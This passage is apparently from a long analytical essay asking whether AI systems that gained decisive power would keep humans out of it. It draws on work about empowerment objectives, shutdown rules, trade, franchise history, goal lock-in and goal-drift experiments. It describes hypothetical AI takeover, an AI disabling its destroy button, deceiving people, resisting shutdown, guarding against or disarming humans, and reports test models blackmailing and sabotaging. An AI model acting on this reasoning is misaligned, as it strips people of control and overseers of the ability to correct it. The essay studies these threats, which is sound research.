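*W* = log<sub>2</sub>(sum of *V*<sup>2</sup> over all possible goals),

where *V* is the probability that the person would achieve a given goal if they had it. Someone who can choose among eight goals and be certain of achieving the chosen one has a power of log<sub>2</sub>8, or 3 bits. Each extra bit is worth one more choice between two certain options. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. A choice between two certain results is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, is worth log<sub>2</sub>(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

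Heitzig and Potham tested such a goal on a robot in a small simulated world where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, because the person could then reach more places.

When there are many people, the robot tries to minimise a total to which each person contributes 2<sup>−*W*</sup>. Taking away a person's last choice between two options raises their contribution from 1/2 to 1. Giving unlimited power to someone else who has two options lowers that person's contribution by at most 1/2. The robot therefore won't take one person's last choice to empower one other person, but it might do so to empower two. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives a more general formula, in which each person contributes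 2<sup>−ξ*W*</sup> and designers can increase ξ to protect the least powerful. To protect one person's last choice against similar gains for everyone else alive, ξ would have to be about 33.

These formulas have a serious weakness as measures of decisive power, because they count only what each person can achieve alone. A single voter among billions has almost no chance of changing the direction of civilisation. If AI systems abolished elections and gave everyone more choice of homes, jobs and holidays, each person's score could rise while humanity lost all its decisive power. Heitzig and Potham mention a possible solution, which is to also count what groups of people could achieve together. A system that gave enough weight to what groups could achieve would have a reason to share decisive power.

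An AI system with the goal of empowering humans might still keep some decisions to itself. Heitzig and Potham considered a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, both of which it can disable. It usually lets people pause it, because its help resumes when the pause ends. But it usually disables the destroy button, because people would lose its help for good. Such a system might let people decide almost everything except whether to get rid of it. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more of their goals, for example by convincing everyone that others will cooperate when they otherwise wouldn't.

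### Freedom from arbitrary power

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that you are free only if nobody could interfere with you whenever they liked. On this republican view, mentioned earlier, even friendly AI rulers would make people unfree. An AI system whose goal was to make people free in this sense would have to give them a check on its power that it couldn't take back at will, however well it ruled. People would then have a share of decisive power, because the system could not settle some important questions without them.

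A formal check of this kind would not be enough. Clark distinguishes two reasons why people might never use an override. They might see accurately what the system is doing and be content with it, which Clark calls trust. Or the system might have distorted their information, reduced their options or made it hard for them to organise, which Clark calls capture. The two can look identical from outside. For example, two countries might each vote every year on whether to dismiss their AI rulers, and always vote to keep them. But if the rulers of one country write all its news, its vote is not much of a check. A system has a reason to prefer trust to capture if its goal values people's informed control, but not if its only goal is human welfare.

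Pettit's account is controversial, and a system that accepted it could still hesitate to let humans back in, because human rulers dominate people too. If the only humans ready to take power were would-be dictators, handing power to them would replace one kind of domination with another. The system might wait until people had institutions that could restrain their leaders, which may be hard to build for people who have never governed anything. But it could not consider the delay harmless, because its own rule would count as domination in the meantime.

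### Rules that no gain can outweigh

All the goals so far allow trade-offs. In the earlier example, a system had a scruple against excluding people, worth 20 points, but excluded them anyway when doing so gained it 56. A rule against excluding people could prevent this if no gain could outweigh the rule.

Benavoli and colleagues work out a version of this for shutdown. Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, which means that enough small gains can outweigh any loss. Benavoli and colleagues drop this property. Their system first compares how well its options respect a shutdown instruction, and considers its task only to break ties. If the task is to prove theorems, the system ranks shutting down on request with none proved above evading shutdown and proving a million. If people tell the system to keep running, it has no reason to shut down.

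Current models don't reliably rank their instructions in this way. Benavoli and colleagues note that in Palisade Research's shutdown experiment, most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in a user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes priority.

A rule with absolute priority is also hard to apply when the system is uncertain. Almost any useful action has some tiny chance of interfering with a later shutdown. If the system must always minimise that chance, it may never start its task. Designers could instead forbid only actions whose chance of breaking the rule exceeds a threshold, but they would have to choose the threshold, and many small risks below it could add up over centuries.

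The wording of the rule matters even more. A rule against *seizing* power may do nothing to end humans' exclusion from power, because AI systems that inherited power from their predecessors could keep it forever without breaking the rule. A rule that required them to hand power back when people asked would end the exclusion, provided that people were able to ask.

It also matters whether the rule limits the system's own actions or sets it a target. A system designed to minimize seizures of power might seize power itself to prevent several others, while a system simply forbidden to seize power would let those others happen. Clark makes a similar point about the few people who hold an override. If the system's goal is total welfare, manipulating one of them counts as only a small loss, but if their autonomy is a strict limit, the system may not manipulate any of them.

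### Whose agency counts

If an AI system's goal values human agency, who gains power depends on whose agency the goal counts. A system might want only its owner to have power, which would end the exclusion of humans as a group but still leave everyone else without power.

A system whose only goal is for humans to have as much power as possible over all of time could still keep them out of power forever. If it expects many more people to live in the future than are alive today, it might keep the present generation out of power in case they made a mistake that left later generations with fewer options. When the next generation arrived, the system would have an even longer future to protect, and might exclude them for the same reason.

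Heitzig and Potham's formula partly guards against this by giving less weight to later power and by penalising uneven power over time. The discount alone may not be enough. In their experiment, each step counted 99 per cent as much as the one before, so all later steps together could count up to 99 times as much as the present one. A strict rule to obey people alive now would avoid the problem, but those people could then leave their descendants with no power.

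The formula's result also depends on the number of people. If two people each have one bit of power, they contribute 1/2 each, for a total of 1. A third person with the same power raises the total to 1.5, which is worse by the system's standards. The formula works for a fixed set of people, but a system that could influence births would have a reason to prevent them. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind in large-scale applications, along with disputes about who counts as human. For example, a system might satisfy its goal by giving power to digital copies of people that it had edited to agree with it.

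A goal of freedom for everyone might also cover AI systems. Clark notes that an override humans can use at any time, for any reason, is the kind of arbitrary power that Pettit's account condemns. If AI systems have interests that matter in the same way as humans' interests, humans who hold such an override dominate those systems. The goal would then rule out unchecked human power over AI systems as well as unchecked AI power over humans. It would favour an arrangement in which each side can restrain the other, which would give humans a share of decisive power.

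Equal treatment of individuals would protect humans much less. AI systems could copy themselves until they outnumbered humans a thousand to one. If every human and every copy had one vote, humans could take part in every decision and still be excluded from power, because the AI systems could settle every important question without them. To have a share of decisive power, humans would need a veto over some of those questions, or another power that didn't depend on their numbers.

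## Humans who pose no threat, and humans worth cooperating with

AI systems that don't care about people may still gain nothing by keeping them out of power. Exclusion takes effort, and the systems may lose help that people would otherwise have given. If the effort and lost help set back the systems' goals more than powerful humans would, exclusion doesn't serve those goals. Usefulness, the premise that exclusion helps with almost any goal, can therefore be false even when nobody in power is benevolent.

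The harm is *pL* + *r*, the expected loss from correction and competition. Let *C* be the cost of excluding people, including guards, surveillance and damage from revolts, and let *S* be the value of the cooperation that the systems would lose by doing it. Active exclusion pays when

*pL* + *r* > *C* + *S*,

with everything measured in terms of the systems' own goal.

*S* includes only the cooperation that humans would stop providing if they were excluded from power. If engineers would maintain the systems' power stations equally well with or without a say in government, their work adds nothing to *S*, however much the systems depend on it.

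### From useful to negligible

Suppose the system from the earlier example, which expects to lose 5 points out of 100 if people have power, slowly becomes more capable.

At first the AI system needs people to operate the mines and chip factories, and many of them would stop working or leave if they lost all say in how things were run. Excluding them would save the system 5 points, but it would use 1 point on guards and lose 10 from reduced cooperation, so it shares power.

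Later, robots take over most of this work, and *S* falls to 0.5. People could still switch the system off or build a rival, so the expected loss is still 5. Excluding people now loses the system only 1.5, so it keeps them out.

Eventually the system is so far ahead that people can hardly affect it. They have a 0.1 per cent chance of correcting it. A correction would still lose it 60 points, and their use of resources loses it 0.1, so the expected loss is 0.001 × 60 + 0.1 = 0.16. People have nothing left to offer, so *S* is zero. But guarding them still takes 1 point, which is more than the expected loss, so the system no longer gains by excluding them.

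| Humans are | *pL* + *r* | *C* | *S* | Does active exclusion pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| useful | 5 | 1 | 10 | No, 5 is less than 11 |
| replaceable | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes, 5 is more than 1.5 |
| negligible | 0.16 | 1 | 0 | No, 0.16 is less than 1 |

Excluding humans isn't worthwhile for the system in two cases, which affect people very differently. It gives humans a share of power if they are useful, but merely stops guarding them if they pose a negligible threat. The system loses 0.16 by leaving these people alone, but it would lose far more by giving them its off switch, because the threat would then no longer be negligible. It therefore has a reason to stop guarding them but no reason to return them to power, so their exclusion may continue without active enforcement.

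### The middle band

Similarly, Bales thinks the argument that AI systems would control people to use their labour or remove a threat works only for systems of intermediate strength, in what he calls the "Goldilocks zone". Weaker systems can't gain power over people, and stronger ones may not seek it, because they can do every job better themselves and human anger poses little threat to them.

For Bales, needing people's work can be a reason to control them, whereas in the comparison above it can be a reason to share power with them. Which is right depends on whether the AI systems can force people to work. If they can, they lose nothing by excluding people from power, and *S* is zero even when they need people badly.

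If their capabilities grow fairly smoothly, AI systems should pass through the middle band at some point. But perhaps any system able to control humanity would already be too capable to need or fear it. Bales also mentions that a system might be very good at seizing power but poor at, say, repairing machinery, so it could both rule people and depend on them. If there were many AI systems, some would probably be in the band at any given time. However, the most capable ones might decide what happened to people, and the others might prefer AI workers to human ones.

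He suggests that disempowerment might therefore be temporary. A system could disempower people while it was in the band and leave them alone once it had outgrown them, particularly if its goals were narrow. People would then be better off, because they could go back to running their own towns and perhaps their own countries. But of the three kinds of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes, this would clearly end only domination. People would still lack decisive power, because AI systems would decide the planet's future.

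Humans who pose no threat might still not be left alone, because AI systems with very broad goals could take their land and energy. Bales adds that modest goals are safe only if few systems have them, since many systems that each took a little could together leave people with nothing. And if people have nothing to offer, AI systems have one less reason to avoid harming them.

### Reasons to exclude negligible humans

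The last row of the table assumes that guarding people still costs 1 point when they have become almost harmless. But the same progress that makes people harmless would probably also reduce the cost of guarding them. If *C* fell to 0.1, an expected loss of 0.16 would be enough to make exclusion worthwhile again. Much of the cost may also come at the beginning. Once the systems have disarmed everyone and taken over the laboratories, continuing to exclude people may take very little effort. Whether exclusion remains worthwhile therefore depends on whether the threat falls faster than the cost of guarding against it, and greater capability alone doesn't determine that.

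An AI system with larger ambitions also has more reason to guard against humans, because it could lose more to a rival, while guarding one planet takes the same resources however much territory the system holds. Suppose that an AI system runs a million star systems of equal value, and that guarding the Earth takes 1 per cent of the output of one of them, or a hundred-millionth of the total. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that unguarded people would build a rival that took a tenth of the total, the expected loss is a ten-millionth of the total, which is ten times what guarding the Earth takes.

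A maximiser, a system that tries to achieve as much of its goal as possible, may act on tiny risks without exaggerating them. It guards against a risk only when doing so would set back its goal less than the expected harm from the risk. A theorem-proving system always gives up some progress to guard against people, because it could have used the same chips for mathematics. A system whose only goal is to keep one garden alive may have robots to spare, so using them as guards wouldn't set back its goal. If every small increase in the garden's chance of survival counts towards that goal, any risk from people would be enough reason to guard against them.

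People might also be harmless only because they are excluded from power. They may be no match for a superintelligence, but they could build another one. If Anyone Builds It describes how an AI system could deal with this by permanently removing humanity's ability to build rivals, or by becoming so strong that no future superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. The second may be impossible, because some attacks may always take substantial resources to defend against. If so, people could soon become a threat once a system stopped guarding against them.

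An AI system could avoid this by banning only a few dangerous technologies, such as advanced chips and AI research. The ban would require few resources and hardly affect any cooperation the system still wanted. But it would keep people out of decisive power, because nobody could challenge the system without the banned technology.

### The case for trade and law

People whose goals conflict don't usually try to disempower one another. Someone who wants a house normally buys or rents one, even if they care nothing for the owner. People don't all share the same goals, or there would be little need for criminal law, but trade, compromise and the courts usually get them more of what they want than theft does. The same might be true for AI systems with strange goals. The law might also keep up with these systems as they become more intelligent, because AI systems would help write and enforce it.

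The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that it matters more for humans and machines to share good law than to share values. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a country where they could earn a living without fear of robbery, and wouldn't worry much about how its people answered surveys about values. Hanson compares humans in a world of vastly more capable machines to someone choosing a country to retire to. They would have few skills to sell but could live well on their savings if the locals respected their property.

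Whether AI systems would keep respecting the law depends largely on why they respect it. Hanson hopes they would use the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with humans. His essay *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommends that both groups live intermingled under the same institutions, with as few formal differences between them as possible. If AI systems confiscated human property under such a law, other AI systems might fear for their own. Salib and Goldstein (2026) cite a similar historical case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Anyone who had lent those merchants money lost it, and foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese at all.

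This kind of damage adds to *C* in the comparison above. But the example shows that powerful institutions can keep confiscating property despite the damage. AI systems might limit it by writing a clear exception into their law, so that no AI system had reason to think it would be next.

### How trade could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein work out the argument for trade using a game between humans and AI systems, set at a time when neither side can easily defeat the other. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would have got from peace.

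They then suppose that humans give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But the two sides can now make small, enforceable deals, such as trading computing power for a vaccine. Each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and the deals can continue.

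Peace also requires trust, because if either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack first. The model also ignores impatience, which can make an attack worth more than any number of deals, though Salib and Goldstein think it would just mean that more deals were needed. If a side values each deal 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000 to it, which is less than the value of attacking a peaceful partner.

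There is some evidence that trade has this effect among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Bales points to research on war showing that, while trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, trade with many countries can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. Similarly, AI systems that could trade with one another would depend less on people.

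### Would people have anything to sell?

An AI system might hire people even if it could do every job better itself. Salib and Goldstein explain this with a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant, Betty, takes an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty even though Betty is slower. Economists say that Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns. Similarly, an AI system that wants to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, because controlling repair robots would use computing power that it could spend on finding primes.

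An AI system gains from cooperating with humans only if they don't use up whatever it is short of. Suppose a robot needs 2 units of energy a day to maintain a server, while a human worker needs 10 units a day to live. If the system is short of energy, employing the human wastes 8 units a day. If it has plenty of energy but is short of chips, the human may be the better choice, because humans don't need chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that when energy is short, the system would do better to take all of it and let people starve.

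They think greater capability could make trade more likely to last, since a very capable system might build fusion reactors and end its energy shortage. The benefit of trade disappears only when a system has no shortages, or when no human can do anything to free up what it is short of. But a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. Hanson points out that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn their keep.

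### Trading without power

The case for trade has a more basic limitation, because people can trade without decisive power. Salib and Goldstein themselves think AI systems could manage without political rights. Foreign companies and immigrants can enforce contracts in American courts although they can't vote in federal elections, and governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, since that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. AI rulers could treat humans the same way. People might own land, run businesses and grow rich by maintaining servers, and still have no say in where civilisation goes. The rulers would get all the benefits of trade, so *S* would be close to zero.

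How much people could demand in return for peace would also depend on how much damage they could do. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40 per cent from fighting and would be better off with any peaceful division that gives it more. If AI rulers instead had a 99 per cent chance of winning, and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, they could expect about 98 per cent from fighting and people about 1 per cent. A peace deal would give people between 1 and 2 per cent. That might be a fortune, but people would have no means of insisting on a share of power as well.

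Bales describes conditions that would put people in a stronger position. They might still have their own AI systems, less advanced than the rulers' but good enough to make retaliation dangerous. If several AI powers were competing, people might ally with some against others. Such conditions are more likely before AI systems gain decisive power, but divisions among the rulers could bring some of these conditions back.

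Without any such leverage, people would depend on a law that the rulers could change. A reader commenting on Hanson's essay objects that any law meant to keep the peace must include effective ways to prevent centralised power. Pensioners have some protection of this kind because they can vote, and because younger people who might like to take their savings expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI systems would have no such expectation.

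However, the rulers' freedom to change the law could also be a problem for them. People who expect to lose whatever they build won't build much, and a promise to let them keep it may not reassure them if the rulers' power is unchecked. The most convincing way to make that promise may be to give up some of the power to break it. In that case the rulers could get people's full cooperation only by sharing decisive power, and *S* might be large after all. This requires that people still have something worth offering, and that the rulers can't get it by force.

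### When elites shared the vote

Between 1830 and 1928, the small, wealthy elite that governed Britain extended the vote to nearly every adult, even though it could expect the new voters to tax it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the main reason was fear of revolution. The Reform Act of 1832 followed years of riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The threat could also come from abroad. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts that reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands followed the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

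Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites gave people votes, and not just money, because the danger of unrest usually passed. An elite could promise generous payments during a crisis and stop them once the crowds went home, and the poor knew this. A promise of votes was more believable because votes changed who would decide on future payments.

Suppose that a revolution would gain the poor 6 a year, after subtracting what it destroyed, and that the elite can pay them at most 10 a year but does so only in years when they are able to revolt. If they can revolt in eight years out of ten, they can expect an average of 8 a year and have no reason to rebel. If they can revolt in only one year out of ten, they can expect an average of 1, so they will rebel when they get the chance unless the elite offers something more lasting. The vote would bring them 10 every year, which is enough to prevent a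 revolution.

So a threat leads to a lasting share of power when it is rare, but only to payments when it is frequent. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Britain and France extended the vote, while Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before real democracy.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that two alternative explanations, changing moral ideas and competition between parties for new supporters, don't fit the timing and politics of the main reforms that gave poorer men the vote. But they accept that British women won the vote mostly because attitudes to women changed. Although sometimes violent, the suffragettes' campaign never seriously threatened a revolution. So people in power have sometimes shared it without a serious threat of revolution.

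### How far the comparison carries

*Democratization or Repression?* (1999), by the same two researchers, models elites that may be able to fight back. A "tough" elite can crush any revolt without losing anything, a "flexible" one can do so but loses something, and a "weak" one can't do it at all. If everyone knows which kind of elite is in charge, the weak one grants full democracy, the flexible one makes a limited concession because it loses less that way than by repression, and the tough one concedes nothing.

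AI systems that securely hold decisive power are hard to threaten. In the comparison above, their *C* is close to zero. The elites who extended the vote were much more vulnerable, partly because they relied on other people to fight for them. In Germany in 1918 and 1919, army units were in revolt when the old order gave way. AI rulers with robot armies would not depend on human soldiers, though they might have to worry about the loyalty of other AI systems.

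AI systems would also have more to lose than Britain's rich did. Democracy cost the rich a good deal in taxes, which rose from about 8 per cent of national income in 1867 to about 19 per cent in 1927, but it left them alive, wealthy and free to keep their goals. Humans who regained power over AI systems might switch them off or give them different goals. In the earlier example, a 90 per cent chance of correction raised the expected loss from 5 to 56. People could promise not to correct the systems, but this promise would be as hard to believe as the elite's promise to keep paying the poor, because those in power could break either promise.

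The history is a better guide to what might happen if AI rulers became vulnerable, for example after a war among themselves or a failure that only human engineers could repair. It suggests that even a brief period of vulnerability could matter, because people who knew their chance would soon pass would have good reason to hold out for a permanent share of power, such as a veto over the choice of the next rulers. The Reform Act of 1832 was a limited concession of this sort. It raised the electorate to 813,000 and left some 23 million people without a vote.

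But a concession made in a crisis may not outlast it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote can't be taken away once it is granted, but France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848 and took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850. AI rulers who had recovered their strength could likewise revoke the veto they had given humans, unless humans also controlled something the AIs still needed.

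## How an AI's goals can change, and in which direction

AI rulers would have a reason to let humans back into power if they came to have a goal that human power served. Range is the premise that this would never happen, because keeping humans out of power would still help the AIs achieve their goals however those goals changed. Whether Range is true depends on what makes goals change, because different causes change them in different directions.

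The goals of whichever AI systems are in power can change in three ways. First, a system's own goals can shift while it runs, because it learns something or meets a new situation. A theorem-proving system, for example, might slowly come to prefer elegant proofs to a large number of proofs. Second, a system can build a successor and fail to pass its goals on. The theorem prover's successor might care only about producing files that a proof-checking program accepts. Third, systems with other goals can conquer the ruling systems or outgrow them, so that the goals in power change even though no system's own goals do. Systems that launch probes, and never cared about mathematics, might take over the successor's power stations.

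### Why goals would drift at all

The reasoning that leads AI systems to exclude humans also leads them to protect their goals, which is why both Omohundro and Bostrom listed goal preservation among the convergent instrumental goals. If AI systems follow this reasoning, their goals change only when they fail to prevent it. So the argument from changing goals seems to depend on AI systems being able to keep humans out of power for centuries while failing to preserve their own goals.

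It is quite possible for AI systems to keep humans out of power without being able to control their successors' goals. Humans may be much weaker than the AI systems, whereas a successor is usually at least as capable as the system that builds it. Similarly, a dynasty can keep its subjects out of power for generations without being able to decide what its heirs will care about.

However, it matters why a system fails to preserve its goals. If it tries to keep them but makes a mistake, it still acts on instrumental reasons, so it will probably keep humans out of power too. If it never tries, because it doesn't pursue everything that would be useful to it, it may not try to exclude humans either. Goal drift in this second case would be evidence against the premise that AI systems act on the incentive to exclude humans (Pursuit).

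Southan, Ward and Semler argue that a rational agent need not resist a change of goals. If they are right, a third possibility is that a system pursues its current goal ruthlessly but doesn't care how long it keeps that goal. Its goals could then change freely while it kept humans out of power to avoid being shut down.

### How an institution could prevent drift

Exclusion could also be permanent because the goals behind it never changed. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the most detailed account of how that might work, assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It argues that an institution with such AI could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

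An AI system's goals are easy to store. Error-correcting codes can make copying mistakes extremely rare, and if copies exist all over the world, no local disaster can destroy them all. But the goals can change even when the hardware works perfectly. The system has to keep learning in order to act, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, learning may shift them. Its concepts may shift as well. If its goal is to restore wild land, for example, it might no longer be clear what counts as wild once the system has redesigned most of the world's plants.

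Forethought suggests several remedies. The institution could frequently reset its systems to a thoroughly tested version. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently, and have them discuss the answer. Systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. The institution could also test copies in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings.

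An institution could also put decisions to a vote. Suppose each of eleven systems has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted far enough to vote the wrong way. If they drift independently, the chance that at least six vote the wrong way is about 1 in 3,400. Voting gives no such protection if one argument would change the minds of all eleven. To guard against that, the institution could refuse to consider the argument. It could go further and halt philosophy, or even technological progress, so that its systems never met a situation it hadn't prepared for.

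Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, but admits it has no argument that identifies and rules out every source of it. One doubt is whether inspection would detect drift. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's researchers are increasingly worried about relying on models' written reasoning, because more of the models' thinking now happens outside it. A supervisor that read only this reasoning could miss a change of goals, so it would need tools that examine a system's internal activity directly.

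Preventing outsiders from taking over may be simpler. If an institution already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, its loyal AI systems could far outnumber the people and disloyal systems they had to watch. Forethought thinks the institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival institution or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. The main exception is an alien civilisation, which might be stronger than the institution when they first met.

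This account concerns institutions whose founders know how to give AI systems the goals they want, and Forethought does not discuss what would be possible after an AI takeover. AI rulers might have gained power because nobody knew how to give AI systems the intended goals. They would then face the same problem with their own successors, though they could study exact copies of themselves and, if they had no rivals, take as long as they liked.

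If AI systems solved the problem of preserving their goals, the exclusion of humans would last even without Range. But the same methods would preserve a goal of sharing power with humans equally well. Forethought also points out that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. Drift may therefore end when some system becomes both able and willing to stop it, and the goals of the systems in power at that moment would last.

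### Random, inherited and selected goals

While an AI's goals are still drifting, later goals might be unrelated to earlier ones. This is the worst case for Range, because a long enough series of random goals would eventually include an exception, but it is also the least realistic. Even a botched successor would probably learn from data, tools and tests that its predecessor supplied.

Inheritance with small changes is closer to how developers build AI systems now. OpenAI writes its specification of model behaviour to cover at most the next three months, and Anthropic expects to change its own in important ways. Even so, Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones.

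If AI rulers inherit their predecessors' goals with small changes, the first rulers' goals matter a great deal. Small changes in random directions partly cancel out, so a hundred of them typically move a goal only about ten times as far as one does. If the first rulers' goals were far from any that would readmit humans, their successors' goals would probably stay far away for a long time. But a few small changes might reverse the decision to exclude humans if the first rulers had learned from human writing to care somewhat about human agency, and had made that decision only because they cared slightly more about something else.

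Inherited changes might all go in the same direction, though, rather than being random, if AI systems think hard about what is worth doing. Forethought acknowledges that institutions willing to pursue philosophy might converge on similar behaviour from very different starting points, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. Whether AI systems kept humans out of power would then depend on what those truths implied about human power, and the answer would be the same for every system that reflected for long enough.

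Competition could also make goals drift in a particular direction. Suppose that systems that want power for its own sake reinvest nearly everything and grow by 3 per cent a year, while systems that spend some of their resources on other things they value, such as gardens and theorems, grow by 2 per cent. If the power-seekers start with 1 per cent of all resources, they will have about 57 per cent after 500 years and more than 99 per cent after a thousand. Almost all resources would then serve different goals than at the start, even if no individual system had changed its goals. Competition may have changed human values in a similar way. Forethought gives the example of agriculture, which favoured large, hierarchical societies and so probably spread acceptance of hierarchy.

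### Can any patient system copy the winners?

The standard reply is that a system can seek power without wanting it for its own sake. If a system that wants to prove theorems sees power-seeking systems getting ahead, it can also reinvest everything and start on its theorems once it is safe to do so. If every system is patient enough to do this, competition gives no final goal an advantage. Forethought includes this among the conditions that might make the world's values stabilize without much deliberate effort.

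If this reply is right, systems can keep their final goals under competition, but they will behave more alike. If keeping humans out of power helps a system compete, even a system that wants humans to have power will keep them out, intending to readmit them when the competition ends, which may never happen. If sharing power with humans helps a system win, even systems that care nothing for people will share it. Under strong competition, whether humans have power therefore depends less on what the surviving systems ultimately want than on whether sharing power puts a system at a disadvantage.

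AI systems would probably keep humans out of power in most cases, even as their goals changed. If humans could veto a system's most important decisions, they would sometimes delay or block them, and rivals not subject to a veto would gain an advantage. Smaller concessions might survive more easily. Leaving people their homes and cities could require so few resources that it would hardly put a system at a disadvantage, but it would not give people decisive power.

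Copying the winners also has a drawback that the reply leaves out. A system that plans to use the power it gains to prove theorems must test each successor carefully to make sure it still cares about theorems. A system that is happy for any successor to have power can skip the tests and build successors faster. Competition may therefore favour systems that care little about preserving their goals, which would keep goals drifting. This effect has a limit, because a system that is too careless about what it passes on will have descendants that share none of its traits, and so don't inherit the carelessness that competition favoured.

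These pressures are much weaker if one system rules alone. Forethought finds it implausible that a new technology would favour some set of values so strongly that a powerless faction could overthrow a dominant coalition that had as many loyal AI systems as it wanted. Parts of the ruling system might still compete for chips and energy, but the system could set the rules for that competition.

Competition is therefore the best support for Range, because it pushes changing goals in a particular direction, usually one that is bad for human power. But it also threatens Continuity, the premise that no handover lets humans back into power, because rival AIs at war might need human allies.

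### Experiments on drift

Researchers have measured goal drift in current models, though only over single long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. Their instructions set a goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Over thirty simulated quarters, news articles and emails from the fund's stakeholders pushed them towards the other goal, without telling them to change goals.

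The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much less of its budget a model put into stocks that suited its goal when it was under pressure. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling a model that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) in the hardest setting.

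Arike and colleagues also looked for early signs of intrinsification, in which an instrumental goal becomes a final one. They told the models to pursue the opposite goal temporarily, as a step towards the main one, and then to switch back. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the models drifted from their main goal afterwards. They found evidence that models increasingly continued the pattern of their earlier actions as the record of those actions grew. This looks more like habit than a new desire, but habit might still keep humans out of power after the original reason for doing so had gone.

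In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All of them kept to the profit goal with almost no drift through thirty steps under pressure. Only the older GPT-4o-mini gave in to the pressure.

The researchers then had each newer model take over from a GPT-4o-mini that had already drifted. The new model saw the original instructions and everything GPT-4o-mini had done, then continued for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure perfectly on their own, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Versions of the models that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

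In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini pursued a temporary goal of low emissions for 32 steps, then kept pursuing it for ten more after it should have switched to profit. Of the models that then took over the portfolio, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected it within ten steps. Most of the others recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks they should have sold.

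Human exclusion could continue passively in the same way. AI successors might put new resources into their own goals and leave in place the arrangements that earlier rulers had made, including those that kept people out of power.

A model can keep pursuing an earlier goal after its instructions change. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for fifteen steps, then rewrote its instructions to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the version of Claude that reasons first mostly did too.

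The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where models had to prioritize insured patients despite pressure to treat the sickest first. After taking over from a GPT-4o-mini model that had given in to this pressure, every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely returned to the assigned goal. So inherited drift depends heavily on the setting, and perhaps on how complicated the task is.

All these goals came from instructions, and the models' trained values stayed the same throughout. The experiments therefore show how a record of past behaviour can override a stated goal, but provide little evidence about how a final goal would change over centuries. They do support the idea that AIs inherit goals from their predecessors rather than changing at random, since the models that drifted moved towards what their predecessor had been doing.

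### Do trained values carry over?

An AI ruler would probably give its successors their goals by training them, and would need those goals to hold in situations the training hadn't covered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well trained goals hold in such situations, using Claude models and fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22 per cent of the time.

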